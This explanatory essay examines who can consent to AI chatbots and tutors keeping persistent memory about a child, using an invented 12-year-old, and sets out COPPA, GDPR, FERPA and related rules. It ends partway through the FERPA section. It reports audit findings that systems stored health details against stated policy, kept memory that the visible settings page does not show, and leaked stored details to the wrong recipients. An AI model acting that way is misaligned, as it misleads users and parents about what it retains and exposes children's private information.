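# Who can consent to an AI system remembering a minor, and for how long

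## What an AI system stores about a child

Persistent memory is information that an AI product keeps about a user after a session ends and uses in later sessions. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude all have it, and developers are building it into AI tutors. With it, an adult doesn't have to repeat an allergy or a job title, and a tutor can resume where the last lesson stopped. Children also use these products, but in most legal systems they cannot consent to this record-keeping themselves. A parent, a school or, in practice, the company that chose the default settings decides for them.

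Four sets of rules affect that decision. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services that collect data from children under 13, while the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) governs access to education records and their disclosure. The European Union has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United Kingdom adds the Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. In *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) point out that most frameworks of this kind were developed for traditional software rather than adaptive AI models. How well they apply to an AI system depends on what it stores about a child and where it stores it.

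Take an invented pupil, Maya, aged 12. At school she practises maths with an AI tutor that the school licenses. At home she uses a general consumer chatbot, often for the same homework. After some months each product has a memory file on her, meaning the stored facts, preferences, summaries or profile that make up its persistent memory of one person. Suppose that both files contain the same three notes:

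- "has mastered fractions, weak on ratios"
- "says she panics in timed tests"
- "may have dyscalculia"

The fractions note condenses her answers to exercises, and the panic note reports something she typed. Dyscalculia is a learning disorder that affects work with numbers, and nobody has assessed Maya for it or suggested to her that she has it. That entry is an inferred note, one that the system concluded about the user and the user never stated. (Strictly, the fractions note is a conclusion too, but a teacher can check it with a ten-minute quiz.)

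### Where the information sits

People use "remembering" to describe several kinds of storage in AI systems. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes between what a model learned in training, what it receives during the current exchange, and what the surrounding application saves for later.

The context is the text the model receives to produce its next reply. It includes the recent messages, the developer's instructions and anything else the application adds. The model itself keeps nothing between messages, so the application sends the conversation so far, or a summary of it, with every new message. Once Maya closes the window, the application no longer needs this text.

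The memory file remains after the session ends, usually in ordinary, searchable storage. Loomba and Leong argue that the law may therefore treat it much like a conventional database of personal information, with the usual duties of access, correction and deletion.

Many products also keep searchable copies of past chats. One common design splits old conversations into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the user asks a new question, the system retrieves the old passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Maya's remark about timed tests can therefore reappear in her own words even if the product never saved a separate note about it. The tutor in *AgentTutor* (2026) keeps its learner records in this kind of database.

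Operators also keep raw logs and backups, including full transcripts, timestamps and submitted answers, for security, repairs or product research. The product may never use these records when it composes a reply. Removing a note from the memory file does not necessarily remove the same information from the logs and backups.

Finally, model weights are the numbers inside the trained model. Ordinary conversation does not change them, but later training on stored conversations can. A child's details may then be spread across the weights, with no separate record to look up. Addae and colleagues note that this makes the rights of access and erasure hard to apply. Attempts to remove the influence of such details from a model are called unlearning.

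### How a note is written, used and revised

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the life cycle of a stored item. A system writes the item, validates it, organises it, retrieves it, acts on it, updates it and at some point forgets it. Errors can enter at every stage.

A tutor can write the fractions note by arithmetic. The learner record that David and Ghosh (2025), in *IntelliCode*, describe for a programming tutor holds mastery estimates, misconceptions, review schedules and signals of engagement. An older method for producing a mastery estimate, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats mastery of a skill as hidden and keeps a probability for it. Let P be the current probability, g the chance of guessing correctly without the skill, and s the chance of slipping despite having it. After a correct answer the estimate becomes

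P′ = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

With P = 0.5, g = 0.2 and s = 0.1, one correct answer raises the estimate to 0.82 and a second raises it to just over 0.95. (The full method also accounts for learning between questions.) If the designer sets the mastery threshold at 0.95, the system records "has mastered fractions" after two correct answers, even if Maya copied both from a friend.

A chatbot has no marked exercises to count, so a language model reads the conversation and picks out what looks useful for later. The panic note came from a sentence Maya typed the evening before a test, but the summary leaves out the evening and the test, and so records a passing worry as a lasting trait. Reading too much into a conversation is the more common risk with inferred notes. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake,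 and the system then records that the user is no longer allergic. The dyscalculia note could arise similarly from a run of ratio mistakes, a few reversed digits and the remark about panicking. Some designers of tutors want more of this interpretation. The tutor in *RegulaTutor* (2026) draws on a learner's emotions and motivation as well as knowledge, although the paper cites evaluations showing how hard it is to turn a long learning history into an accurate diagnosis.

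Incidental wording can also prompt a chatbot to save a note. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) found that when users pasted in text containing words such as "remember", most of the chatbots tested stored more personal details than after ordinary chat. If Maya pasted in a worksheet headed "Remember to show your working", a chatbot might likewise store more about her.

A validation step could catch such mistakes by checking where a note came from and whether the evidence supports it. Ding and colleagues call this step "the missing gate". Without it, the system stores weak guesses alongside well-founded facts, and when it later merges entries to save space, it can shorten "may have dyscalculia" to "dyscalculia".

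Some applications then search for the notes that match a new question and insert them into the prompt, while others place the whole memory file in front of every prompt. The tutor in *DeepTutor* (2026) starts each session by assembling a block of text from earlier interactions and excerpts of the learner's profile. When the session ends, it converts the exchange into a structured trace and saves that to memory. The model treats the inserted notes as part of its input and cannot check them independently, and Maya does not see them being inserted. If the dyscalculia note leads the tutor to give her only easy ratio problems, she gets no chance to solve hard ones, and the record will continue to support the note.

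Notes about a child go stale when the system doesn't update them. Ding and colleagues warn that an old entry can override fresh evidence because nothing marks it as expired. Maya may learn ratios from a workbook over Easter without either product observing it, or forget her fractions over the summer while the file still lists them as mastered. Corrections to one of her files also don't carry over to the other, so if a teacher has the dyscalculia note removed from the school tutor, the copy at home remains.

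### Whether memory helps children learn

There is less evidence that AI memory raises attainment than one would expect from the educational argument for it, which is that a human tutor who forgot the pupil every night would be a poor one.

The best support comes from a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). All students had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. The researchers randomly assigned each student either a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard, or a sequence that an algorithm adapted to a running estimate of that student's starting level, likely ceiling and speed of learning. The algorithm updated the estimate from the student's attempts at problems and the quality of their exchanges with the chatbot, and it used performance in earlier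 modules to set the starting estimate for the next one. Among the 770 students analyzed, those with the adapted sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices, which by some estimates equals six to nine months of schooling. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

That is a real benefit from keeping information about a learner, though the students were older than Maya and, as The Hechinger Report noted, had volunteered. The trial tested the order of problems, not a chatbot's memory, and relied on one narrow kind of information, an estimate similar to the fractions note. It doesn't support storing a remark about panic or a guess about a disorder.

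A trial with children of Maya's age was less encouraging. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Whole grades were randomly assigned either to their usual remedial maths sessions or to sessions on the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The programme raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what the same site achieves without AI. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days. *One Click Away* leaves open whether richer features, including "memory of the student", would lead more students to use it. Khan Academy already used one stored record, each child's latest scores on a standard test, to place the child at the right level.

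Research on tutors built from language models offers little to justify keeping a learner's record for any particular length of time. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 papers on these tutors and concluded that AI tutors can teach under the right conditions. Twenty of the papers modelled what the learner knows, and 14 of those used that model to choose what the tutor did next. Only nine combined such a model with an explicit teaching policy and some measured outcome. Ten of the 88 measured learning in real people, and one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

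### What audits of memory files found

Nobody outside the companies can inspect memory systems directly, so researchers have studied them by collecting real users' files and by planting invented facts.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data from 80 adult ChatGPT users, who used their GDPR right to obtain copies of their data and donated them. The data from 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memory entries, 96% of which ChatGPT had created without a request from the user. The study counted an entry as requested only when the user's message contained a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". This would miss indirect requests, but hardly enough to change the finding that most entries were unrequested.

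About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in its specially protected categories, most often about health. Over a third of participants had health information stored, although OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details unless the user asks. A state of mind appeared in 52% of the entries, most often a desire, followed by intentions, emotions and beliefs. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in big career decisions, similar to Maya's panic note. The figure for states of mind is more reliable than the one for personal data, because the model's labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time for states of mind and only 74% for personal data.

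Another automated check rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences, leaving 9% with weak support or none. Some of that 9% appeared unsupported only because the check could not see files that users had uploaded, but other entries did lack support. For example, when a user asked for bands like Nirvana, the system stored the note "User likes Nirvana". A wrong guess about music does little harm, but the dyscalculia note is the same kind of error, and a 12-year-old is less likely than these adults to look for it.

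In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues gave two fictional people 83 personal attributes each, with values too unusual for a chatbot to produce by chance. They had them chat about everyday tasks on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, without asking the products to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history, left the persistent memory in place, and looked for the attributes. ChatGPT had retained 81% of them, including nearly all those about health. Copilot had retained 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%.

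Users could see much less than this. ChatGPT's memory page showed 40% of the attributes, while Gemini and Copilot showed none. On average across the five products, asking directly ("Do you remember my…?") revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the visible page did, although for Claude the two matched. Part of the difference may come from leftover copies of the deleted chats rather than a hidden memory file, since the same team found that deleted material sometimes still surfaced. Either way, a parent checking Maya's settings can find nothing on the page while the chatbot still has the information.

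### When a note surfaces in the wrong place

Even an accurate note can do harm if it is shared in the wrong setting. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether the flow of information follows the norms of the setting, so no fact is private or public in every setting. The panic note is appropriate in a revision plan, but not in a message that Maya asks the chatbot to write to her chess team captain.

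Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) built *CIMemories* to test this in language models. They generated ten fictional adults with an average of 147 attributes each, placed each person's details before the prompt as stored memories, and asked models to carry out about 45 tasks per person, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan. For each task, they labelled which details the recipient needed and which were out of place, and discarded any label on which three simulated attitudes to privacy disagreed. They counted an out-of-place detail as a violation if it appeared in at least one of five attempts at the task.

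The rates ranged from 15% of details for GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25%. These are worst-case figures over many tasks, so they do not mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages leaked something. Much of the leakage comes from repetition. A detail with a 5% chance of leaking in one reply has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of leaking at least once in five. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's violations grew from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after forty, and a similar pattern can be expected when a child uses a chatbot daily for years.

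GPT-4o got its low score while also leaving out more than half of the details that recipients needed. Instructing models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem either; they tended to share everything or nothing. They could usually pick the right subject area but not the right details within it. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included most of the financial facts that mattered, but also some that the office should not have received. A chatbot that made the same mistake for Maya would mention dyscalculia in a message to her teacher because the message was about maths.

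Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are dated, but the design that produced them is still common. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) observes that earlier work assumes a flat list of notes, leaving the model to work out which are relevant as it replies. It proposes grouping the notes by area of life. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) showed experimentally that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it start volunteering stored details where they do not belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

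### The legal vocabulary

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to be true or supplied by that person, so all three of Maya's notes qualify, including the guess. Loomba and Leong point out that California's privacy law also expressly covers inferences that a business uses to profile someone. They add that a false note breaches the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. Health data has extra protection, and a note that a child may have a learning disorder very plausibly counts as health data.

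European law divides responsibility for personal data between a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and a processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. The company behind Maya's home chatbot is normally the controller of the chatbot's memory file on her. For the tutor, the school is usually the controller and the vendor its processor, but a vendor that uses pupils' chats for its own purposes, such as training a new model, becomes a controller for that use.

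Proxy consent is permission that a person or body gives on a child's behalf, as when Maya's father ticks a box for her. Assent is the child's own agreement, which others may seek even where it has no legal force. The two can conflict. Her father may accept the chatbot's memory while Maya would be mortified to learn of the panic note, or she may want the tutor to track her progress when he does not.

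Consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the organisation's legitimate interests, unless the person's rights outweigh them. The regulation gives particular weight to children's rights in that balance. Health data needs a further justification. The GDPR's rule on parental consent for online services applies only where the service relies on consent, whereas COPPA requires parental consent by default and lists exceptions. A European state school will often rely on its public task to run a tutor, in which case it would not need consent from Maya's parents for the tutor to remember her.

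## When a parent's consent is needed and what it covers

In the United States, services covered by COPPA normally need a parent's consent to collect, use or disclose personal information from a child under 13. If Maya lives there, the company behind her home chatbot cannot rely on a public task or its own legitimate interests instead. Congress passed COPPA in 1998 and left the details to a regulation, the COPPA Rule, which is enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. The Rule was last amended in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amendments. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) contains the amendments, the objections to them and the FTC's answers, several of which are directly relevant to AI memory.

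### Which services must ask

COPPA covers a service if it is directed to children under 13 or its operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC looks at all the circumstances to decide whether a service is directed to children. The 2025 amendments list evidence it may consider, such as marketing plans, what the company tells customers and business partners, reviews, and the ages of users on similar services. The agency considered exempting companies whose own analysis showed few child users, but dropped the idea, partly because small firms could least afford such an analysis.

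A service aimed mainly at children must treat every user as a child. A "mixed audience" service, which is directed to children but not as its main audience, may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. It must ask neutrally, without a pre-filled age or any encouragement to lie, and with a few exceptions it must not collect personal information before the visitor answers. A general-audience service does not have to find out its users' ages.

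Maya's AI tutor at school is directed to children because it was built for pupils her age, although her school may be able to consent in her parents' place. Her home chatbot is probably a general-audience service. Helping with homework doesn't change that, since the FTC accepts that a service isn't child-directed just because its content is suitable for children. If the company adds a section designed for children, COPPA applies to that section. In the rest of the chatbot, COPPA applies to Maya's use only if the company knows that she is 12.

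### How a company comes to know a child's age

The clearest evidence of actual knowledge is an age the user has given. In its case against Iconic Hearts, the company behind the anonymous messaging app Sendit, the FTC alleged that over 116,000 users had reported an age under 13, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. The agency also alleged that parents and children had repeatedly sent the company complaints that mentioned a child's age.

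A chatbot's memory can also contain evidence that a user is a child. Suppose Maya types "I'm 12 and I don't get ratios", and the chatbot saves the note "user is 12", which no employee reads. The FTC has said that a general-audience service can gain actual knowledge that a user is a child without a formal age check, but it has not said whether a note written by software is enough. If the chatbot uses the note to simplify its explanations, the company would have trouble arguing that it does not know Maya's age.

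A company that never looks for such evidence is in a safer legal position than one that does. Looking is also risky because an age check may involve collecting a photograph or other personal information from a child before a parent has agreed. One industry commenter asked the FTC for an exception for this, but the agency did not grant one in the 2025 amendments. In February 2026, however, the FTC promised in its COPPA enforcement policy statement on age verification not to take action against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect personal information to determine a user's age without a parent's consent.

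The promise has conditions. The company must:

- use the information only to determine age, and delete it promptly afterwards
- share it only with third parties that it has reasonable grounds to trust and that have given written assurances
- describe the collection clearly in its privacy policy
- keep the information reasonably secure
- take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be accurate

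It must also comply with the rest of COPPA. A selfie Maya takes for an age check therefore cannot be stored in her memory file. The statement's definition of age verification includes software that infers a likely age from various signals, so a chatbot could estimate her age without first asking her father.

If an age check identifies a user as 11, as in the FTC's example, the company has actual knowledge that the user is a child and needs a parent's consent to collect anything further that the Rule covers. The FTC's policy statement removes one legal risk of checking ages but does not require companies to check. It is only an enforcement policy, which the FTC can withdraw, and the FTC said it intended to review the Rule itself on this point.

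### Notice to the parent and proof of who is consenting

Before a company asks for consent, it must send the parent a direct notice explaining what personal information it intends to collect from the child, how it intends to use it, which third parties (by name or category) will receive it, and for what purposes. The notice must also tell the parent that they can allow collection and use without allowing disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. If the parent does not reply within a reasonable time, the company must delete the contact details it collected to ask for consent. A fuller notice on the service itself must give both the names and categories of recipients, as well as the company's retention policy.

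Children's advocates wanted the direct notice to match each type of information with its use. The FTC agreed that this would sometimes help parents, but did not require it because it feared the notices would become long and complicated. A chatbot company can therefore list "chat content" among the things it collects and "personalising responses" among its uses, without telling Maya's father explicitly that a worry she types may become a lasting note.

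The consent must also be verifiable, which means that the company has to use a method reasonably designed, given available technology, to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. Addae and colleagues list signed forms, payment cards, video calls and checks of government identity documents among the accepted methods. The 2025 amendments made some of them easier to use and added others:

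- **Payment card.** The company no longer has to charge the card, as long as the payment system notifies the account holder of each transaction. One compliance programme had told the FTC that even when parents knew they would get the money back, they used this method at most 11% of the time.
- **Knowledge questions.** The adult answers multiple-choice questions that a child of 12 or under in the household could not reasonably answer.
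- **Face match.** Software compares the adult's photo identification with a live image of their face, a trained person confirms the match, and the company promptly deletes both images.
- **Text plus.** The parent consents by text message, and the company then confirms by a second text, a letter or a phone call.

These methods mostly show that an adult is involved, and the company has to assume that the adult is Maya's parent, which is usually reasonable. Text plus is the weakest method because Maya could give the number of a phone she controls, so a company may use it only if it doesn't disclose children's information. The required strength of the check therefore depends on whether the company discloses the data, not on how sensitive the data is. A chatbot company that discloses no children's information can use text messages to get consent for storing a guess that a child has a disorder,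 but it would need a stronger method if it disclosed even a child's reading level.

Buddy AI, a language-learning app for children under 12 in which a cartoon robot talks with the child, failed at these basic steps. It had 20 million downloads in 2024. According to BBB National Programs' *Following Children's Advertising Review Unit Inquiry, Buddy AI Comes into Compliance* (2025), the unit, an industry self-regulation body, found that the app's privacy notice was not clear and complete and was not prominently linked where it should have been. It also found that the company had neither made reasonable efforts to notify parents directly nor obtained verifiable parental consent before collecting children's information. The company corrected these problems during the investigation. The decision was not an FTC enforcement action and barely concerns memory, but a parent who never receives a request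 for consent cannot limit what a tutor remembers.

COPPA does not require parental consent in some cases, and two of these exceptions show why persistent memory normally needs it. A service may collect a recording of a child's voice to answer a request if it collects nothing else, uses the recording for no other purpose and deletes it immediately after responding. A service may also use a persistent identifier, such as a code used to recognise a returning device, to support its internal operations, but under that exception it may not collect other personal information or use the identifier to build a profile of a specific person. A memory file is meant to keep information after the response, and its notes amount to a profile.

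### What a company may not demand, and what needs a second consent

The Rule forbids a company from requiring more personal information than is reasonably necessary for a child to take part in an activity. The home chatbot does not need notes from last month to explain one ratio problem, so there is a good argument that it must work for Maya with its memory off. The school tutor has a better case for keeping some record, because it cannot adapt her exercises without an estimate of what she has mastered.

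This ban does little about the panic note, however, because it restricts what a company can require a child to disclose, and nobody required Maya to mention her panic. A chatbot draws out such remarks by offering an open text box and replying in a friendly way.

The most important change for AI in 2025 is that a company must now obtain separate verifiable parental consent before it discloses a child's personal information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC treats a disclosure as integral if it is necessary to provide what the customer is asking for. It does not treat disclosures as integral if they are made in return for payment or other benefits, for advertising, or to train or develop AI.

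The company may ask for this second consent during sign-up or later, for example when the child first reaches a feature that involves sharing. The parent must take an affirmative step separate from agreeing to the collection and use of the data. Consent obtained through a misleading or manipulative screen does not count. The company may not deny the child access because the parent refuses this second consent. The FTC removed a sentence saying so from its draft only because it considered the ban already in force.

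Suppose the school tutor's vendor sends Maya's questions to another company's model to generate replies. That disclosure is probably integral, because the tutor could not answer without it. If the model company also keeps her questions to train its next model, the vendor needs separate consent.

The wording leaves a large gap because it covers only disclosures to third parties. A chatbot company that trains its own model on its users' chats is using them, not disclosing them. The company must describe that use in its notice, but the parent's first consent can cover it. Maya's father might therefore see two requests from a small tutoring firm that shares chats with an outside developer, but only one from a large AI company that trains on them itself, even though the possible effect on the model weights is the same. Parents who have heard that the FTC "requires separate consent for AI training"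 could easily miss this difference.

### Whether COPPA covers a guess about a child

The Rule's definition of personal information covers identifiers, including names, email addresses, photographs and persistent identifiers. It also covers information about the child or the parents "that the operator collects online from the child and combines with an identifier". Maya's chatbot account contains such an identifier. Her answers to exercises and her remark about timed tests plainly came from her. The note "may have dyscalculia" is also about her, but it is less clear that the company collected it from her.

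In its 2024 proposal, the Federal Trade Commission concluded that COPPA did not cover inferred data. One consumer group objected that parents should be told what a company has assumed about their child and be able to delete it, because disclosing those assumptions might embarrass or stigmatise the child. Industry groups asked the agency to confirm that inferences were not covered. In the final text, the FTC kept its definition of personal information and stated that data inferred from "information collected from sources other than a child" cannot be personal information under the Act. It did not say whether data inferred from information collected from a child can be.

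The argument for excluding the note is that COPPA regulates data collection, and Maya never gave the company a diagnosis; software produced one afterwards. The FTC also removed from the amendments a phrase that would have covered all data derived from a child's voice, walk or face, because some of that data could not identify anyone. Computed data such as faceprints is still covered, but a faceprint identifies a child, unlike a guess about a disorder.

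There are better arguments for counting the dyscalculia note as collected from Maya, although the FTC has not confirmed this reading. If all inferences fell outside the Act, the FTC would have had no reason to single out those derived from other sources. The Rule defines collection as gathering personal information from a child "by any means", and the note is based entirely on Maya's ratio mistakes, her reversed digits and her remark about panicking. Excluding inferences would also exclude conclusions such as "weak on ratios", so a company could escape much of COPPA by deleting children's words and keeping only its summaries of them.

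Even on the narrow reading, the company needs the parent's consent, because it used Maya's answers and remarks to produce the note, and COPPA requires consent for use as well as collection. The narrow reading would change what the parent can do afterwards, since the rights to review and delete apply to personal information collected from the child.

Whether COPPA covers an inference also depends on who supplied the information behind it. If Maya's father mentions her trouble with numbers from his own account, or the school uploads an old assessment, an inference drawn from that alone falls outside COPPA. The same note can therefore be covered in one product and not in another. The GDPR's definition of personal data, by contrast, does not depend on who supplied the information.

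### Article 8 and the ways around it

Article 8 of the GDPR, the rule on children's consent, applies only where a company relies on consent and offers an online service directly to a child. A child under 16 then needs the consent or authorisation of someone with parental responsibility, though member states can lower the age to as little as 13. The age is 16 in Germany, 15 in France, 14 in Austria and 13 in the UK, which kept the regulation after leaving the EU. Maya is below all of these ages. The company must make reasonable efforts to verify the parent's role, but the regulation doesn't list approved methods.

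A provider can avoid Article 8 by choosing another legal ground. If the chatbot company relies on its contract with the user, it must show that the memory is necessary to perform that contract. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice required the processing to be objectively indispensable. It doubted that personalised content met that standard where a company could provide the service without it. A chatbot can answer Maya without remembering her, so the contract is a weak basis for her home memory file. The provider of a tutor sold specifically for adaptive practice could more easily defend its mastery estimates on this ground. A 12-year-old may also be unable to enter into a binding contract under national contract law, which Article 8 leaves unchanged.

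Legitimate interests are an easier legal basis. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of European data protection authorities, set out the three conditions for relying on them. The company or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh that interest. The same conditions apply to memory, although the guidelines are about web scraping.

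The chatbot company would say its interest is giving users continuity between sessions. It would then have to explain why it could not do this with less data, for instance by keeping Maya's level in maths but not her remarks about her feelings. Her age counts against the company in the balancing test. The EDPB accepts that safeguards can affect the balance, such as excluding certain categories of data from collection. A memory that saves anything potentially useful about a 12-year-old should not pass, but one limited to school topics, with a visible off switch and a short retention period, might. In practice, the company makes the first assessment itself.

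If the assessment holds, the company does not have to ask a parent or verify anyone's identity. It still has to explain what it does, and Maya has a right to object, or her father could object for her. The memory stays on until one of them does, whereas COPPA would require her father's consent before it was turned on.

### Why the health note is different

This route does not work for the dyscalculia note if the note is health data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data and other specially protected categories unless an exception applies, and neither a contract nor legitimate interests is among the exceptions. Some exceptions cover doctors, employers or public bodies acting under specific laws, but explicit consent is the only realistic one for a consumer chatbot.

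A mistaken note about a disorder needs the same justification as a correct one, even if the company presents it as a guess by writing "may". The regulation's explanatory text counts information about a disability or the risk of a disease as health data, and in the Meta case the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. It is less certain that the panic note counts as health data. Nerves before a test are ordinary, but if the system rewrites the remark as "has test anxiety", the note begins to describe a condition.

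Explicit consent means an express statement that refers to the sensitive data, so a general agreement to "personalisation" is not enough. The text leaves some doubt about who must give it for Maya. Article 8 sets age limits only for consent used as an ordinary legal ground, and a company could rely on legitimate interests as that ground and on explicit consent only for Article 9. The age limits would then not strictly apply, and whether Maya could consent herself would depend on whether a child of 12 can understand what she is agreeing to. A company that accepted Maya's own click as explicit consent to a record of a possible disorder would be taking a considerable legal risk.

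### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, could make consent rarer still, but none of its changes to the GDPR is law yet. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). As Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text.

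According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88bis would allow companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system. The word "operate" matters for memory because using a child's notes to compose a reply is part of operating a chatbot. KIberblick adds that many AI providers already rely on legitimate interests for training, though the legality has been disputed.

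Critics disagree with the Council over how much of the balancing test would remain. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would presume that a company's interest prevails whenever it uses AI, and that the text's safeguards, such as the right to object, already apply. If noyb is right, Maya's age would lose most of its weight. Rudl says the legal basis is still Article 6, which contains the balancing test. On that reading, a regulator could still conclude that a child's rights outweigh a company's interest in remembering her. The European Trade Union Committee for Education had urged governments to reject an earlier draft. Its statement, *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), focuses on the use of students' and teachers' data for AI.

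The package also affects the health note. The Commission did not change the definition of specially protected data (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*), but it proposed exempting some data used by AI from the restrictions (Digital Policy Alert, *Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus Regulation (EU 2025/0360)*). The Council's version would allow the use of sensitive data for training AI models under new safeguards (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). If the final text extended such an exemption to memory files, a company might be able to keep the dyscalculia note without explicit consent. Until then, Article 9 applies in full.

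### How the age limits compare

India goes further than Europe or the United States. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which the government is phasing in, treats everyone under 18 as a child and requires a parent's verifiable consent. It also restricts tracking children, but the accompanying rules exempt schools when they track pupils for educational activities or safety. In India, Maya's school could let the tutor follow her progress without asking her father, but the home chatbot would need his consent until she turned 18.

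| Jurisdiction | Who needs a parent's consent | When the requirement applies |
|---|---|---|
| United States (COPPA) | Children under 13 | On covered services, unless an exception applies |
| European Union (GDPR) | Children under 16, or under a lower national limit of at least 13 | When an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent |
| United Kingdom | Children under 13 | As in the EU |
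| India | Everyone under 18 | By default, with exemptions for schools and some other bodies |
| Canada (federal law) | No fixed age | When the child cannot give meaningful consent |

The age limit alone is a poor guide to how often providers ask for a parent's consent. Germany's limit is three years higher than the American one, yet a German 12-year-old may use a chatbot whose provider relies on legitimate interests rather than consent and never contacts her parents. Canada's approach accounts better for differences between children, but Addae and colleagues point out that it is hard for an AI application to judge what a particular child understands.

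### Consent to notes that do not exist yet

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The FTC uses nearly the same words for a parent's separate consent to disclosure. Open-ended memory makes it difficult for consent to be specific and informed. Suppose Maya's father reads this on the home chatbot's sign-up screen: "We remember helpful details from your child's chats to personalise answers." He learns where the information comes from and roughly why the company wants it, but not that the system will draw its own conclusions or what they might be about.

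A company could answer that consent is specific enough if it fixes the purpose and the kinds of data, since people often consent without knowing the result. A parent who agrees to an eye test does not know what the optician will find, and no notice could list everything a child might type over the next year.

That works well for the tutor's mastery record. Maya's father can understand which skills the tutor assesses, what results are possible and how it uses them to choose the next exercise. He doesn't need to know that she will turn out to be weak on ratios.

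The comparison with an eye test is much less convincing for a general chatbot. An optician checks for particular problems by known methods and tells the parent what they found. A chatbot's conclusions aren't limited to particular problems, so it can infer a disorder from homework on ratios, or something about the family's finances from a complaint about dinner. Its maker cannot predict which subjects these conclusions will cover, and nobody has to tell the parent when a new one appears. The company's stated limits may not help. Dash and colleagues found health information in many users' memory files despite OpenAI's policy against saving it unless asked, so even a parent who had read that policy carefully would have been misinformed.

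A longer notice could mention feelings, health and possible learning difficulties. This would tell parents more, and some would refuse. But a list that covered everything the system might conclude would amount to permission for everything, so the consent would hardly be specific. COPPA is less strict here because it allows a notice to describe information and uses in general terms. A vague sign-up screen might satisfy the American rules on collection and still fail the European test for consent.

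The company could instead ask again when something sensitive comes up. The FTC already lets companies ask later for consent to disclosure, and a chatbot could hold back any health-related note until a parent agreed. Of Maya's three notes, probably only the one about dyscalculia would trigger a request, so her father would not get many. But the system would still have drawn its conclusion before asking, and by asking, it would present its guess to him as news about his daughter.

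A single agreement at sign-up can therefore cover "has mastered fractions, weak on ratios". It can perhaps cover the panic note, if the company has said plainly that it records what children say about their feelings. It cannot cover "may have dyscalculia", because when Maya's father agreed, neither he nor the company knew that the chatbot would start assessing her for a learning disorder.

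## When a school can decide in a parent's place

In the United States, a school can often give a vendor, such as the provider of an AI tutor, information about its pupils and let the vendor collect more from them without asking their parents. Two laws have to permit this. FERPA controls what the school may release from its records, and COPPA controls what the vendor may collect from a child under 13. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) can return the decision to parents when a school questions pupils about certain sensitive subjects.

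### The school official exception

FERPA applies to schools that receive funds from the US Department of Education, as nearly all public schools do. Such a school generally needs a parent's written consent before it releases a pupil's education records, or personal details taken from them. There are exceptions for emergencies, audits and some kinds of research, but vendors mostly rely on the one for "school officials". The Department's regulations extend this exception to outside contractors. Its guidance extends it further, to companies that provide online educational software, although neither the statute nor the regulations mention them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), a contractor must meet these conditions:

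- It performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees. Teaching maths and marking practice questions clearly qualify.
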